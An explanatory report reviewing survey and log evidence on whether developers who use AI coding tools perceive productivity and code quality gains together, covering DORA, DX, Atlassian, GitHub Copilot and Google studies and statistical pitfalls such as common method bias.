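# Do perceived productivity and perceived code quality rise together when developers use AI coding tools?

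## The question and how it is measured

AI coding tools write, complete or change code for developers. The companies that make them promise higher productivity, and researchers often begin testing that promise by asking developers. Suppose a developer reports in a survey that AI saves her four hours a week, and is then asked whether her code has become better or worse. She may say it is better because the tool handles the dull parts well and leaves her time for the rest. She may say it is worse because she used to spend those four hours rereading and testing her work. Or she may say it is better mostly because she likes the tool. Researchers have used surveys, activity logs and experiments to find out whether the two answers tend to go together, and whether either matches what happens to the code.

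Four hours a week is a typical estimate of the time developers save by using AI tools. DX, which sells productivity measurement to engineering managers and so has a stake in the subject, collects these estimates from its customers' developers. In late 2025, its *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* put the average at 3.6 hours a week, and at 4.1 for people who used the tools daily. A newer page, *AI measurement framework*, puts these figures at 3.9 and 4.72.

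### What the tools do

Early AI coding tools suggested code as the developer typed. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), written by GitHub's own researchers, describes how GitHub Copilot did this. Copilot sent the code around the developer's cursor to a language model, which predicted what might come next, from the rest of a line to several lines. The developer could accept the suggestion or keep typing. Chat tools came alongside completion, and with these the developer describes a problem in words and gets back code to paste in.

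DORA, Google's research programme on how teams deliver software, listed four modes of AI use in its 2025 *Survey Questions*. They are completion, chat, a collaborative mode in which AI makes broad, coordinated changes to a body of code, and an agent mode in which it works in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight".

How much code a developer has to read depends on how they use the AI tool. Someone who accepts a completed line has usually seen it. Someone who gives an agent a whole task may get back changes to twenty files and must decide how many to open. So "AI saves me four hours" may not mean the same thing for a Copilot user in 2022 and someone who runs agents in 2026, and results from the earlier period of code completion don't necessarily apply to agents.

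### The two answers

Perceived productivity is a developer's own estimate of how much more or faster they work with the tool. Some surveys measure it as a quantity. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) asked developers at the bank BNY Mellon how much time Copilot saved them in an average week, with five answers ranging from no saving to "2+ hours per week". A developer who saved four hours would therefore give the same answer as one who saved fifteen. Other surveys ask only for a direction. DORA asks, "In the last 3 months, how has AI impacted your productivity at work?", and respondents choose one of seven points from "extremely decreased" to "extremely increased".

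Perceived code quality is a developer's judgement of whether the code has become better or worse, usually on a five-point scale. DORA again used seven points, with "no impact" in the middle. Its questionnaire also has a separate item on the quality of the code behind the respondent's main application, which is easy to confuse with the first. The two can differ because a developer can maintain a poor old system and still believe that AI has improved the code she adds to it.

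Some studies combine perceived productivity and perceived code quality into one score. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) asked scientists who program how far they agreed with nine statements. One was "I complete programming tasks faster when using this tool"; another was that the code they wrote with the tool was better than what they would have written without it. Both count as productivity under SPACE, the framework behind the questionnaire, which divides productivity into satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. O'Brien and colleagues averaged all nine answers. This suited their purpose, but the average can't show whether speed and quality rise together because it includes both.

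"Better" is also vague. A login page is correct if it lets the right people in and keeps the wrong ones out. It is secure if an attacker cannot get past it by typing a database command into the name field. It is maintainable, or easy to change, if the password rule is in one place rather than copied into six. Programmers call shortcuts like that copying technical debt, because they make later changes slower or riskier. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies and treated correctness, security, maintainability and complexity separately. The studies reported both improvements and risks.

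Dana learns about these properties at very different speeds. Within minutes she runs the page and sees whether it works. A security hole may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and the six copies of the password rule won't cause a colleague trouble until next spring. If a survey asks her about "quality" in general, she probably answers mostly from what she has been able to see.

### Counting both gains

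Many published surveys report only the separate percentages of developers who say they work faster and who say their code is better. Those percentages don't show how many developers say both. If 70% say they work faster and 60% say their code is better, the share who say both could be as high as 60%, if everyone who sees better code also feels faster, or as low as 30%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible.

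Researchers also want to know whether developers who report larger gains in speed also report larger gains in quality. They often use Spearman's rho, a number from -1 to +1 that measures how closely two rankings of the same people agree. The example below applies it to Dana and four colleagues, with quality rated from 1 (much worse) through 3 (no change) to 5 (much better).

| Developer | Hours saved a week | Rank | Quality rating | Rank | Difference in rank |
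|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | -1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | -1 |
| Dana | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Emil | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. With n people and no ties, rho is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² - 1). For five people this gives 1 - 24/120, or 0.8. If Emil had claimed twenty hours, rho would still be 0.8, because he would still rank first. Because rho uses only the order of the answers, it is a sensible choice for surveys, where nobody knows whether the step from "slightly" to "moderately" is as large as the next one up. In real surveys many people give the same answer. They then share an average rank, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the ranks.

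The table covers only five people, and randomly shuffling their quality ratings would give a rho of 0.8 or more one time in fifteen. A high rho also does not mean that most people report both gains. Only Carla and Emil report both a time saving and better code, so the joint share is 40%. In another team, all five might report both gains, a joint share of 100%, but rho would be negative if those who saved the most time gave the lower quality ratings.

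### Three meanings of "move together"

The 0.8 comes from comparing different people on one day, as does most of the survey evidence. In the BNY Mellon study, 86% of developers were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Among the 2,754 who answered both questions, the correlation was 0.34 (Pearson's r, which uses the answers as numbers, not ranks). Nearly 400 people were very satisfied with a saving of about half an hour, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or unhappy. The study measured satisfaction, not code quality, but it suggests that a favourable answer to one question is a poor predictor of a favourable answer to another.

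A year later, Dana might save six hours and rate her code 2, while Emil saves eight and rates his 4. Emil is still ahead on both, so a survey taken that day would again show speed and quality going together. But each of them has gained two hours and lost a point of quality. The relationship across people can be positive every year while the relationship within each person is negative. Anyone deciding whether Dana should use more AI needs the within-person figure, which requires repeated surveys of the same people.

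Teams and companies are a third level of measurement. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summed up that year's research by saying that AI improves throughput, often while reducing stability. Throughput is how much software change teams release, and stability is how rarely those changes break something. One common measure of stability is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault needing repair. Dana may still find her own code better while stability falls, because her company may be releasing more changes than it can test. Comparisons between companies can also make AI look more helpful than it is. A firm with excellent testing may adopt AI sooner, and would then look both fast and reliable for reasons that have little to do with the tools.

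### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for favourable answers on both productivity and quality is that the tools are good. They write routine code that is correct more often than a tired person's, and developers spend some of the time saved on tests they would otherwise have skipped. Actual speed and quality then rise together, and the survey answers reflect this.

Speed could also come from less verification, meaning less reading, testing and reviewing of AI-written code before anyone relies on it. This is the usual explanation for the claimed speed-quality trade-off, in which faster work with AI produces worse code. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues found that scientists who made less use of practices such as testing and code review rated themselves more productive with AI. The best single predictor of feeling productive was the number of lines people usually accepted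 at once, though it explained only about a tenth of the variation. The researchers acknowledge other possible explanations. Less practised programmers may really gain more, and some people accept long blocks as a rough draft and then rewrite them.

This second explanation need not produce a negative rho, with the fastest developers reporting the worst code. Developers who check their code less also find fewer faults, so they may sincerely rate it higher. A positive correlation between the two ratings is therefore not evidence against a trade-off between speed and actual code quality.

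The remaining explanation is that both answers express a general opinion of AI. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general liking or dislike influences every specific rating. The nine statements in O'Brien's survey covered frustration, learning, speed and understanding other people's code, yet the answers were so closely correlated that no separate groups stood out. Ziegler and colleagues had found much the same among Copilot users in 2022. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a tool that helps with all of these things at once, so the pattern cannot show which explanation is correct.

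### Common method bias

The halo effect is one form of a wider problem. Common method bias is correlation that arises because both answers come from the same person in the same questionnaire. The standard account is by Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (2003), and it lists many causes besides liking: people want to appear consistent, some tend to agree with any statement, and questions that share a scale invite similar ticks. Their article also has a formula for the size of the effect:

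observed correlation = true correlation × √(t₁ × t₂) + method correlation × √(m₁ × m₂)

Here t is the share of the variation in each answer that reflects what was asked, m is the share that reflects how it was asked, and the method correlation is how similar the two ways of asking are. For attitude questions, the article uses averages from earlier research of 0.298 for t, 0.407 for m and 0.556 for the method correlation. With these values, a true correlation of zero gives an observed correlation of 0.556 × 0.407, or about 0.23, so two unrelated attitudes would appear weakly related. A true correlation of 1 gives an observed correlation of only 0.52, because so much of each answer is noise.

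The averages are old and come from psychology, education and business, not from software teams, so 0.23 is a rough guide. The floor also depends on which measures are compared. It is 0.13 between an attitude and a measure of job performance or satisfaction, and an estimate of hours saved may be closer to that case. Still, a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 between perceived productivity and perceived code quality would be hard to distinguish from no real relationship.

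Researchers disagree about how much common method bias matters. In a newer review, *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 24% of the variation in survey items comes from the measurement method. They list Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, among the scholars who think the danger is exaggerated. The bias can also push a correlation below its true value. For example, developers who believe that fast work is sloppy may rate their code lower because they have just said they are fast.

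Researchers who survey AI users know about the problem, but their usual check is weak. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, used Harman's single-factor test, which checks whether one factor accounts for most of the variation in all the answers. One factor accounted for 40.23%, below the customary limit of 50%. The researchers found this reassuring but acknowledged that the test has known limits and that they could not rule out the bias.

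### Which data would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations could be true of the same team. The tool might help with routine work, developers might check long changes less carefully, and enthusiasts might rate everything too generously. But each would lead us to expect different results from measures other than the questionnaire.

| Explanation | The two survey answers | Measured speed and quality | Time spent checking |
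|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools | Rise together | Both rise | Steady or higher |
| Less checking | May still rise together | Speed rises, quality falls | Lower |
| General opinion of AI | Rise together | Little relation to the answers | No particular pattern |

The most useful step is to measure productivity and quality from different sources. Speed can be measured with timed tasks or telemetry (automatic records of edits, commits and debugging sessions), and quality with tests, security reviews or faults found after release. Because developers don't supply these numbers themselves, their overall opinion of a tool can't create a link between the two measures, as it can when they rate both. Telemetry needs careful interpretation, because many edits in a week may reflect productive work or repairs.

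Repeated surveys also control for stable temperament. If Dana is naturally fond of new tools, this raises both years' answers and cancels out when researchers compare her answers across years. But if her enthusiasm grows between surveys, say after a successful launch that the whole company credits to AI, the increase does not cancel out.

Records of how much developers check their code are the most direct evidence on the trade-off between speed and quality. If speed gains are smaller among developers who review as much as they did before, that suggests at least part of the gains came from less checking. But these developers may also differ from the others in skill or in the kind of work they do. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning who gets the tool for each task, timing the work, and having people judge the code without knowing which was written with the tool.

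## Earlier evidence: Google's engineers and the first Copilot survey

Google was surveying the same engineers repeatedly before AI coding tools were in common use. Its Engineering Satisfaction survey goes to a third of the company's engineers every three months, and each group receives it again nine months later. In *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?*, Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) used answers from 2018 and 2019 to find out what makes engineers feel productive, and whether good code comes before or after fast work. The study doesn't cover AI, but few other studies follow both productivity and code quality in the same people over time.

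### Google's engineers, 2018 to 2019

In the survey, engineers rated how productive they had felt at work over the past three months on a five-point scale. They also reported how satisfied they were with the quality of the code on their own projects. The second question covered all of a project's code, including what colleagues wrote, rather than a tool's effect on an engineer's own work.

Engineers differ in lasting ways, such as their training or a habit of ticking the top box. Cheng and colleagues removed these differences with a model of each engineer's productivity rating:

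y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + β·D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the rating that engineer i gives at time t, α is everything about that engineer that stays the same, λ is anything that affects everybody at that time (a company bonus, say), D is a possible cause such as satisfaction with the code, and ε is the remainder. Subtracting the first survey from the second makes α disappear:

Δy = Δλ + β·ΔD + Δε

So β depends only on changes. It is positive if the engineers whose satisfaction with their code rose most also had the largest rises in self-rated productivity. Subtraction doesn't remove the effects of changes specific to one person between surveys, such as finding or losing a good mentor.

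The researchers tested 39 possible causes on 2,139 engineers. Satisfaction with project code had a coefficient of 0.105 (p < 0.001) and was the strongest of the 39 on a common scale. Satisfaction with the outside code a project relies on had no detectable effect. Together, the 39 causes explained only about 10% of the variation in how ratings changed.

Cheng and colleagues read the coefficient to mean that moving from "Very dissatisfied" to "Very satisfied" raises self-rated productivity by 10.5%. Because the model uses logarithms and the scale runs from 1 to 5, the increase for the full move is closer to 18%. Either effect is modest. An engineer who rated her productivity at 3 would rate it between 3.3 and 3.6 after the largest possible improvement in her opinion of the code.

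### Which came first

Good code may be quicker to change, or productive engineers may have more time to tidy their code. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues looked at whether a change in either code quality or productivity was followed by a change in the other. They report in their abstract that rises in perceived code quality tend to precede rises in perceived productivity, and not the reverse. But each engineer rates their productivity only once every three quarters, too seldom for this test, so the researchers used measures from Google's logs instead. They tested whether a rise in satisfaction with project code came before faster recorded work, using data on 3,389 engineers.

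| Measure from the logs | After satisfaction doubles | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Active coding time per change | 10% less | 0.03 |
| Time from starting a change to sending it for review | 12% less | 0.10 |
| Time from sending it for review to merging it | 22% less | below 0.01 |
| Time from merging to deployment | No detectable effect | 0.85 |
| Number of changes merged | No detectable effect | 0.87 |
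| Lines of code changed | No detectable effect | 0.69 |

The paper's prose assigns the 22% to deployment, but this report follows its results table, which assigns it to review. Engineers finished each change sooner but did not merge more changes. None of the six measures predicted later satisfaction with the code.

The order of events is less certain than the abstract suggests. Both changes are measured from the third quarter of 2018, satisfaction to the second quarter of 2019 and speed to the third. Three of the four quarters overlap, so much of the speed-up could have happened at the same time as the change in satisfaction. In the reverse test, the printed dates show the change in quality ending a quarter before the change in productivity that might have caused it. This may be a misprint, but it makes the null result hard to interpret.

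Common method bias can't explain the link between perceived code quality and speed, because the speed figures come from logs. If developers work faster in code they think is good, a tool that speeds up writing but leaves worse code behind could slow them down some months later.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether engineers' self-rated productivity was related to their logged activity. A statistical model using six log measures identified the engineers who called themselves very or extremely productive with 83% precision and 99% recall. These figures may make the model look better than it is, because a model that labelled nearly everybody productive would also reach about 99% recall, and its precision would be about the share of engineers who gave themselves those ratings.

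Google acted on the results with conferences on code quality and an award for cleaning up code. From mid-2019 to early 2021, the share of engineers satisfied with code quality rose by about 22%, and the share who felt highly productive rose by about 18%. The researchers say it is difficult to attribute these increases to their own work, and the period includes the move to working from home.

### What people mean by the two words

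Cheng and colleagues list as a weakness of their study that some engineers at Google may have taken "productive" to include doing good work, and others to mean finishing things quickly. In January 2020, Storey, Houck and Zimmermann asked 131 developers and 34 managers at Microsoft to define productivity and quality in their own words (*How Developers and Managers Define and Trade Productivity for Quality*, 2021).

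Half of the developers defined productivity by activity, such as tasks finished or pull requests (proposed code changes) opened, compared with 21% of managers. Managers mentioned the quality or results of the work more often than developers did (67% against 35%). The two groups agreed more about what quality means: most people in both mentioned robustness, which covers reliable, tested and secure code, and about a third or more mentioned code that is easy to change later.

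When Storey and colleagues asked whether people had traded quality for productivity, 52% of developers and 59% of managers said yes. Many had deadlines to meet. Others wanted to unblock colleagues who were waiting for a first version, or to release a feature early and improve it based on users' reactions. Old code was another reason, since nobody dared to fix it all. Several accepted a trade only temporarily, with a plan to repair the code or an easy way to undo a release. One developer who had settled for simpler tests said that this "hits us in the head later".

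About a third of each group said they made no such trade-off. "For my job, improving quality IS productivity," one developer wrote. The researchers noticed that many of the trade-offs people described were really between two kinds of quality, such as on-time delivery and thorough tests.

The sample is small and from one company, and only 9% of the invited developers and 5% of the managers replied. But the answers matter for any survey that asks about both productivity and code quality. If a developer counts good code as part of being productive, her two answers will tend to agree because the questions overlap, even without a halo effect. If she counts pull requests, an AI tool that opens more of them makes her more productive by that measure, regardless of the code's quality.

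### The first Copilot survey

In early 2022 GitHub, which makes Copilot, emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying a free preview of the tool. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 replies, from about 12% of those invited, to records of how each person used Copilot. People who volunteer for a preview and agree to receive emails about it probably like it more than most developers would.

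| Aspect of productivity | What the statements said about working with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Overall | More productive |
| Satisfaction | More fulfilled; less frustrated; able to focus on more satisfying work |
| Performance | Faster progress in an unfamiliar language; better code than without Copilot |
| Communication | Learning from the suggestions |
| Efficiency | Staying in the flow; finishing tasks faster; finishing repetitive tasks faster; less mental effort on repetitive tasks; less time searching |

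Ziegler and colleagues averaged the twelve answers into one score, and only one of the twelve is about code quality. A developer who strongly disagrees that her code is better (1) and answers 4 to everything else still gets a favourable score of 3.75. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) report in *Lost at C* that 84% of the respondents had a positive overall score. That figure doesn't show how many thought their code was better, or how many reported gains in both productivity and code quality.

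In a smaller study, *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers did a task with Copilot and then answered a questionnaire based on GitHub's, with separate questions on speed, productivity and code quality. Seventeen said they had finished faster and 16 that they were more productive, while six were concerned about the quality of their code. At least two people therefore said they had finished faster but were concerned about quality.

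### One attitude or several gains?

Researchers usually measure how well a set of questions hangs together with Cronbach's alpha. For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another, it is approximately

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ziegler and colleagues say that the aspects of productivity were highly correlated, but they give no alpha. O'Brien and colleagues gave scientists nine similar statements and found that each one correlated between 0.68 and 0.80 with the average of all nine. If 0.74 is typical, the statements correlate with each other at about 0.49, which gives an alpha of about 0.9. This is a rough estimate for a different group of people, but it is high by the usual standards.

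A high alpha is weaker evidence than it looks because alpha rises with the number of questions. Twelve questions that correlate at only 0.3 would still have an alpha of 0.84. Alpha also doesn't show why the answers agree, since a halo effect would raise it just as a generally helpful tool would. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that nobody has rigorously tested the scale's reliability or validity.

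The answers may reflect a general attitude to AI tools. GitHub worded all twelve statements in Copilot's favour, so anyone inclined to agree with statements scores high on all of them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Innovation in Software Engineering* (2026) found a single factor in the answers to seven questions meant to cover several subjects. One of those questions was about how ready the respondent's organisation was for AI, which isn't a benefit of the tools. Well-prepared companies may gain more from AI, but general enthusiasm would explain the single factor just as easily.

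The same link appears without AI. *Exploring Gender Bias in Remote Pair Programming among Software Engineering Students* (2023) asked students whether they would have been more productive, and written a better program, alone or with their assigned partner. The two answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, which for two questions means a correlation of about 0.71. Good partners may help with both, or students who enjoyed working with their partner may have rated everything higher.

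GitHub's later article on the Copilot survey, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, has the best evidence that the answers reflect more than a general attitude toward the tool. Developers who were more proficient in their main language were less likely to say that Copilot improved their code, but more likely to say that it kept them in the flow and sped up repetitive tasks. If the answers depended only on how much developers liked Copilot, proficiency would shift them all in the same direction. The effects are small, with no coefficient much above 0.1, so a general attitude may still account for much of the agreement among the answers. But perceived speed and perceived quality can diverge, which makes sense because experts have less room to improve their code and just as much boilerplate to type.

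The choice of statements matters too. Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The Fast and Spurious*, also based a survey on the SPACE framework, but found no validated questionnaire for it and adapted older ones. Under "performance" they asked about lines of code changed, tests passed and new programming interfaces learned, but not whether the code was better. Among their 415 practitioners, the median for every aspect was in the neutral range, even for frequent AI users. GitHub's scores were favourable, but the difference may come from the respondents or the questions, and sharing a framework doesn't make the two results comparable.

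### What the score had to do with accepted suggestions

Of the usage measures Ziegler and colleagues examined, the share of suggestions a person accepted correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.24. This correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation. It held within every experience group, so it did not arise only because beginners accepted more suggestions and gave higher scores.

The researchers had expected a closer link between perceived productivity and whether accepted code stayed in place, since a suggestion that the developer soon deletes has wasted her time. But the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 with perceived productivity, and after ten minutes the correlation was zero. They explain, reasonably, that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the developer rewrites it. Unchanged code is also not necessarily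 good code. Still, the result fits the idea that feeling productive depends more on getting help than on what later happens to the code. People who already like the tool may also accept more of its suggestions.

### What carries over to agents

In 2022 the average accepted suggestion was about 53 characters long, less than a line of code. Developers working with agents don't make a comparable series of small decisions that can be counted, so a result about acceptance rates can't simply be applied to agents. Later surveys do little to fill this gap. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 surveys from 2023 to 2025 in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. Most concerned ChatGPT or Copilot, only four covered quality assurance, and the reviewers noted the absence of work on agents.

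Google's log measures have a similar problem, because active coding time per change is much less informative when an agent does the typing than when a person does. Google's engineers were faster in good code, presumably because they had to read and alter it themselves. Developers who review and repair an agent's code still have to do that, so bad code should still slow them down. Data from 2018 and 2019 can't show whether messy code slows the agents as well.

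## Large surveys of developers and companies: DORA and DX

GitHub's 2022 survey went to volunteers who were trying out a preview of Copilot. In the summer of 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world. Nine in ten used AI at work, up from 76% a year earlier according to TechTarget (2025), and they typically spent about two hours a day with it. Salva (2025) reports in *How are developers using AI?* that over 80% of respondents said AI had raised their productivity and 59% said it had improved code quality.

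Most of the perceived productivity gains were modest. Jellyfish's *AI as Amplifier*, an article based on a conversation with DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, reports that 13% of respondents said their productivity had increased extremely, 31% moderately and 41% slightly. Almost half of the 85% who reported an increase called it slight.

DORA surveyed product managers as well as developers, so some respondents who rated code quality may seldom read code. The survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025, according to Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and developers have handed much more of their coding to AI since then. Google sells AI coding tools, as do GitHub and GitLab, which DORA (2025) lists among its research partners, so all three companies benefit from favorable results.

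### How large can the overlap be?

Salva gives the two percentages separately, so they only set limits on the share of respondents who reported both. If 80% and 59% are exact, that share is between 39% (80% + 59% − 100%) and 59%, the smaller of the two. If the answers were independent, it would be 47% (80% × 59%).

| Overlap | Both gains | More productive only | Better code only | Neither | Correlation |
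|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 39% | 41% | 20% | 0% | -0.42 |
| Answers unrelated | 47% | 33% | 12% | 8% | 0 |
| Largest possible | 59% | 21% | 0% | 20% | +0.60 |

The last column treats each answer as a yes or no. With j for the joint share, the correlation is

correlation = (j − p·q) / √(p·(1 − p)·q·(1 − q))

The denominator is 0.197, so the correlation could be anywhere from (0.39 − 0.472) / 0.197 = −0.42 to (0.59 − 0.472) / 0.197 = +0.60. It can't reach +1 because more people reported higher productivity than reported better code. DORA's percentages are therefore consistent with a fairly strong positive correlation, a fairly strong negative one, or none.

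At least 21% of respondents felt more productive without thinking their code had improved. They didn't necessarily think it was worse, since they could also answer "no impact."

The limits also depend on what counts as a gain. If all 85% from the breakdown count as more productive, the share reporting both gains lies between 44% and 59%, and at least 26% felt more productive without seeing better code. If only a moderate or extreme rise in productivity counts, 44% qualify, and the share reporting both gains lies between 3% and 44%. DORA asked about productivity and quality on seven-point scales, so if the same people answered both questions, a seven-by-seven table of their answers would show the exact share.

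In DORA's survey, 23% of respondents trusted AI's output "a little" and 7% "not at all", while 80% felt more productive. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one respondent in ten must have felt more productive while placing little or no trust in the output. This would fit Salva's suggestion that people use AI as a support and keep their own judgement. The 30% who distrusted the output and the 59% who thought AI had improved their code add up to less than 100%, so it's possible that nobody was in both groups.

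### Faster delivery, less stable releases

DORA also asked about throughput and stability. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) report in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput and better product performance in 2025, but with lower throughput in 2024. It was associated with lower stability in both years.

A halo effect does not easily explain the stability result. The delivery figures are also self-reported, so if enthusiasm for AI made every answer more positive, heavy users should have described their teams as both fast and reliable. But they may answer a factual question about failed releases more soberly than a question about what AI has done for them.

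Harvey and DeBellis think that AI increases the volume of changes, and that teams without strong automated testing and quick feedback can't handle the increase. Teams with loosely coupled systems, in which one part can change without disturbing the rest, saw gains, while teams with tightly coupled systems saw little or no benefit. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence compares different teams at one point in time, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as being under more pressure to ship.

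### An academic survey and Stack Overflow's

Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), who were not selling a tool, surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025 for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. They asked separately how AI had changed productivity and the quality of the work, and their respondents also perceived improvements in both. Few of the 19 earlier questionnaires the researchers list had asked about both productivity and quality.

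Giray and colleagues also asked how respondents' organisations measure productivity and quality, and found that most have no objective metrics for either. So a developer who says that AI has improved her code usually has no figures to check that against. They therefore describe their results as practitioner sentiment.

The sample wasn't random, and the researchers tried to allow for this by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the 204 responses to estimate how much each percentage might vary by chance. But bootstrapping can't correct for who chose to answer, and people with strong views on AI may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

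Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is far larger, with 30,903 responses, though only about half of respondents answered the AI questions described here. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, licenses its archive to companies that build AI, so it also has a stake in the subject. Of those who answered, 62% had a favourable attitude to using AI at work and 22% an unfavourable one. This attitude is closer to the general liking that could produce a halo effect, and is not a measure of perceived productivity or perceived code quality.

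A survey that asked for all three could estimate how much of the link between speed and quality runs through general attitude. If perceived productivity and perceived quality correlate at r, and each correlates with attitude at a and b, the correlation that remains among people with the same attitude is

remaining correlation = (r − a·b) / √((1 − a²)·(1 − b²))

If r is 0.5 and a and b are both 0.6, the remaining correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22, less than half of the original. But a developer may like AI because it has made her faster and her code better, and in that case controlling for her attitude also removes part of the real effect.

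Stack Overflow also reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. That includes 48% who trust the output when they can easily verify it and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Because much of this trust is conditional, the rise may overstate how much confidence in AI's code has grown.

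### Atlassian's fall from 68% to about 25%

Atlassian, which sells AI tools and software for planning and tracking development work, surveys developers every year. In its *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% of developers said generative AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the share reporting savings of ten hours or more was 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) and 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

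The 2025 figure was remarkably high to begin with:

| Hours saved a week, 2025 | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4 to 10 | 31% |
| 11 to 20 | 46% |
| 21 to 30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 15 hours, roughly four times the 3.6 hours that DX found among its customers' developers later that year. More than a fifth of Atlassian's respondents said they saved more than 20 hours a week. Part of the difference arises because Atlassian asked about savings across the whole working week, while DX asked about AI coding tools.

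In March 2025 the polling firm Wakefield Research recruited 3,500 people by email in six countries, half of them managers. The 2026 survey covered a little over 1,100 developers and about 400 leaders. Samples of that size have a margin of error of two or three points, so a fall of more than 40 points can't be due to chance, though a change in the wording or recruitment could explain it. Over a similar period the average saving among DX's customers rose from 3.6 hours in late 2025 to 3.9 in early 2026, so it seems unlikely that most developers lost the benefit of their tools. Another possible explanation for the fall is that after two years with AI, developers find it harder to guess how long a task would take without it.

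Atlassian has changed its questions before. In 2024 it asked how much AI tools had improved developers' productivity, and 30% said not at all, 32% slightly, 22% moderately, 11% very much and 5% extremely. The 2025 report summarizes this as only 38% having seen any time saving, but that figure leaves out everyone who answered "slightly", and the question was about productivity, not time. Comparisons between Atlassian's surveys therefore need care even when the topic stays the same.

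The 2025 report also includes quality in its definition of developer productivity ("delivering high-quality software at speed"), as some of the Microsoft developers in Storey and colleagues' survey did.

Inside IT reports that in 2026, 87% of developers agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-written code. The same developer could report both, for example after writing a feature in a morning instead of two days and then spending the afternoon reviewing it. In 2025, developers had named improving code quality as the main thing they did with the time AI saved them. Extra review might be part of that improvement, or it might be needed just to keep quality where it was.

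Another 2026 figure is doubtful. Inside IT reports that 72% said there was more friction in their work than before AI, while InfoQ reports that 28% noticed less friction. These add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed no difference.

### DX: throughput and ratings in 500 companies

DORA and Atlassian rely on what people tell them, while DX combines surveys with automatic records from its customers' systems. DX isn't wholly independent of Atlassian, since the two worked together on Atlassian's *Developer experience report 2024*. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (Reock, July 2026) covers more than 500 organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and compares the results with earlier quarters back to the third quarter of 2025.

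| Measure | Where it comes from | Change over the four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes merged per engineer per week, weighted by complexity | Logs | From 1.42 to 1.94, up 37% |
| Size of a code change | Logs | Nearly doubled |
| Perceived rate of delivery | Survey | Steady at about 67% to 70% |
| Code maintainability (how easy the code is to understand and change) | Survey | Up 3.8% |
| Change confidence (trust that a change won't break something) | Survey | Down 6.1% |

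Engineers merged over a third more work. They reported saving more hours with AI, but in the same surveys they didn't feel that their teams delivered any faster. In his summary, Reock puts the latest saving at over six hours a week on average, but his detailed section gives that figure only for heavy users. Perceived productivity rises or stays flat depending on whether DX asks about hours saved or speed of delivery. Waiting for reviews could explain the difference, because a developer who writes a change in ten minutes and waits two days for approval has saved time without delivering much sooner.

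Perceived quality splits in a similar way. According to Reock, maintainability and change confidence used to rise and fall together, but now maintainability is rated higher and change confidence lower. He suggests that AI helps developers understand the code in front of them, but that they trust the code they release less. If so, the higher maintainability rating may not mean better code, because an assistant can make a tangled function easier to work with by explaining it, without making it less tangled. A single question about "code quality" would blend the two ratings and might show no change.

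### Do faster companies rate their quality lower?

Reock concludes that "Speed and perceived quality are not moving together". His evidence is a comparison between kinds of company:

| Type of company | Weekly merged changes per engineer, first to last quarter | Perceived software quality |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 1.5 to 2.1 | About 72% to 73% |
| Traditional industries, such as retail and manufacturing | 0.97 to 1.2 | About 77% to 79% |

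The same pattern appears in narrower groups. Financial services had the lowest throughput and the highest perceived quality, at 77% to 81%. Healthcare had the highest throughput in the latest quarter, but its quality ratings were near the bottom.

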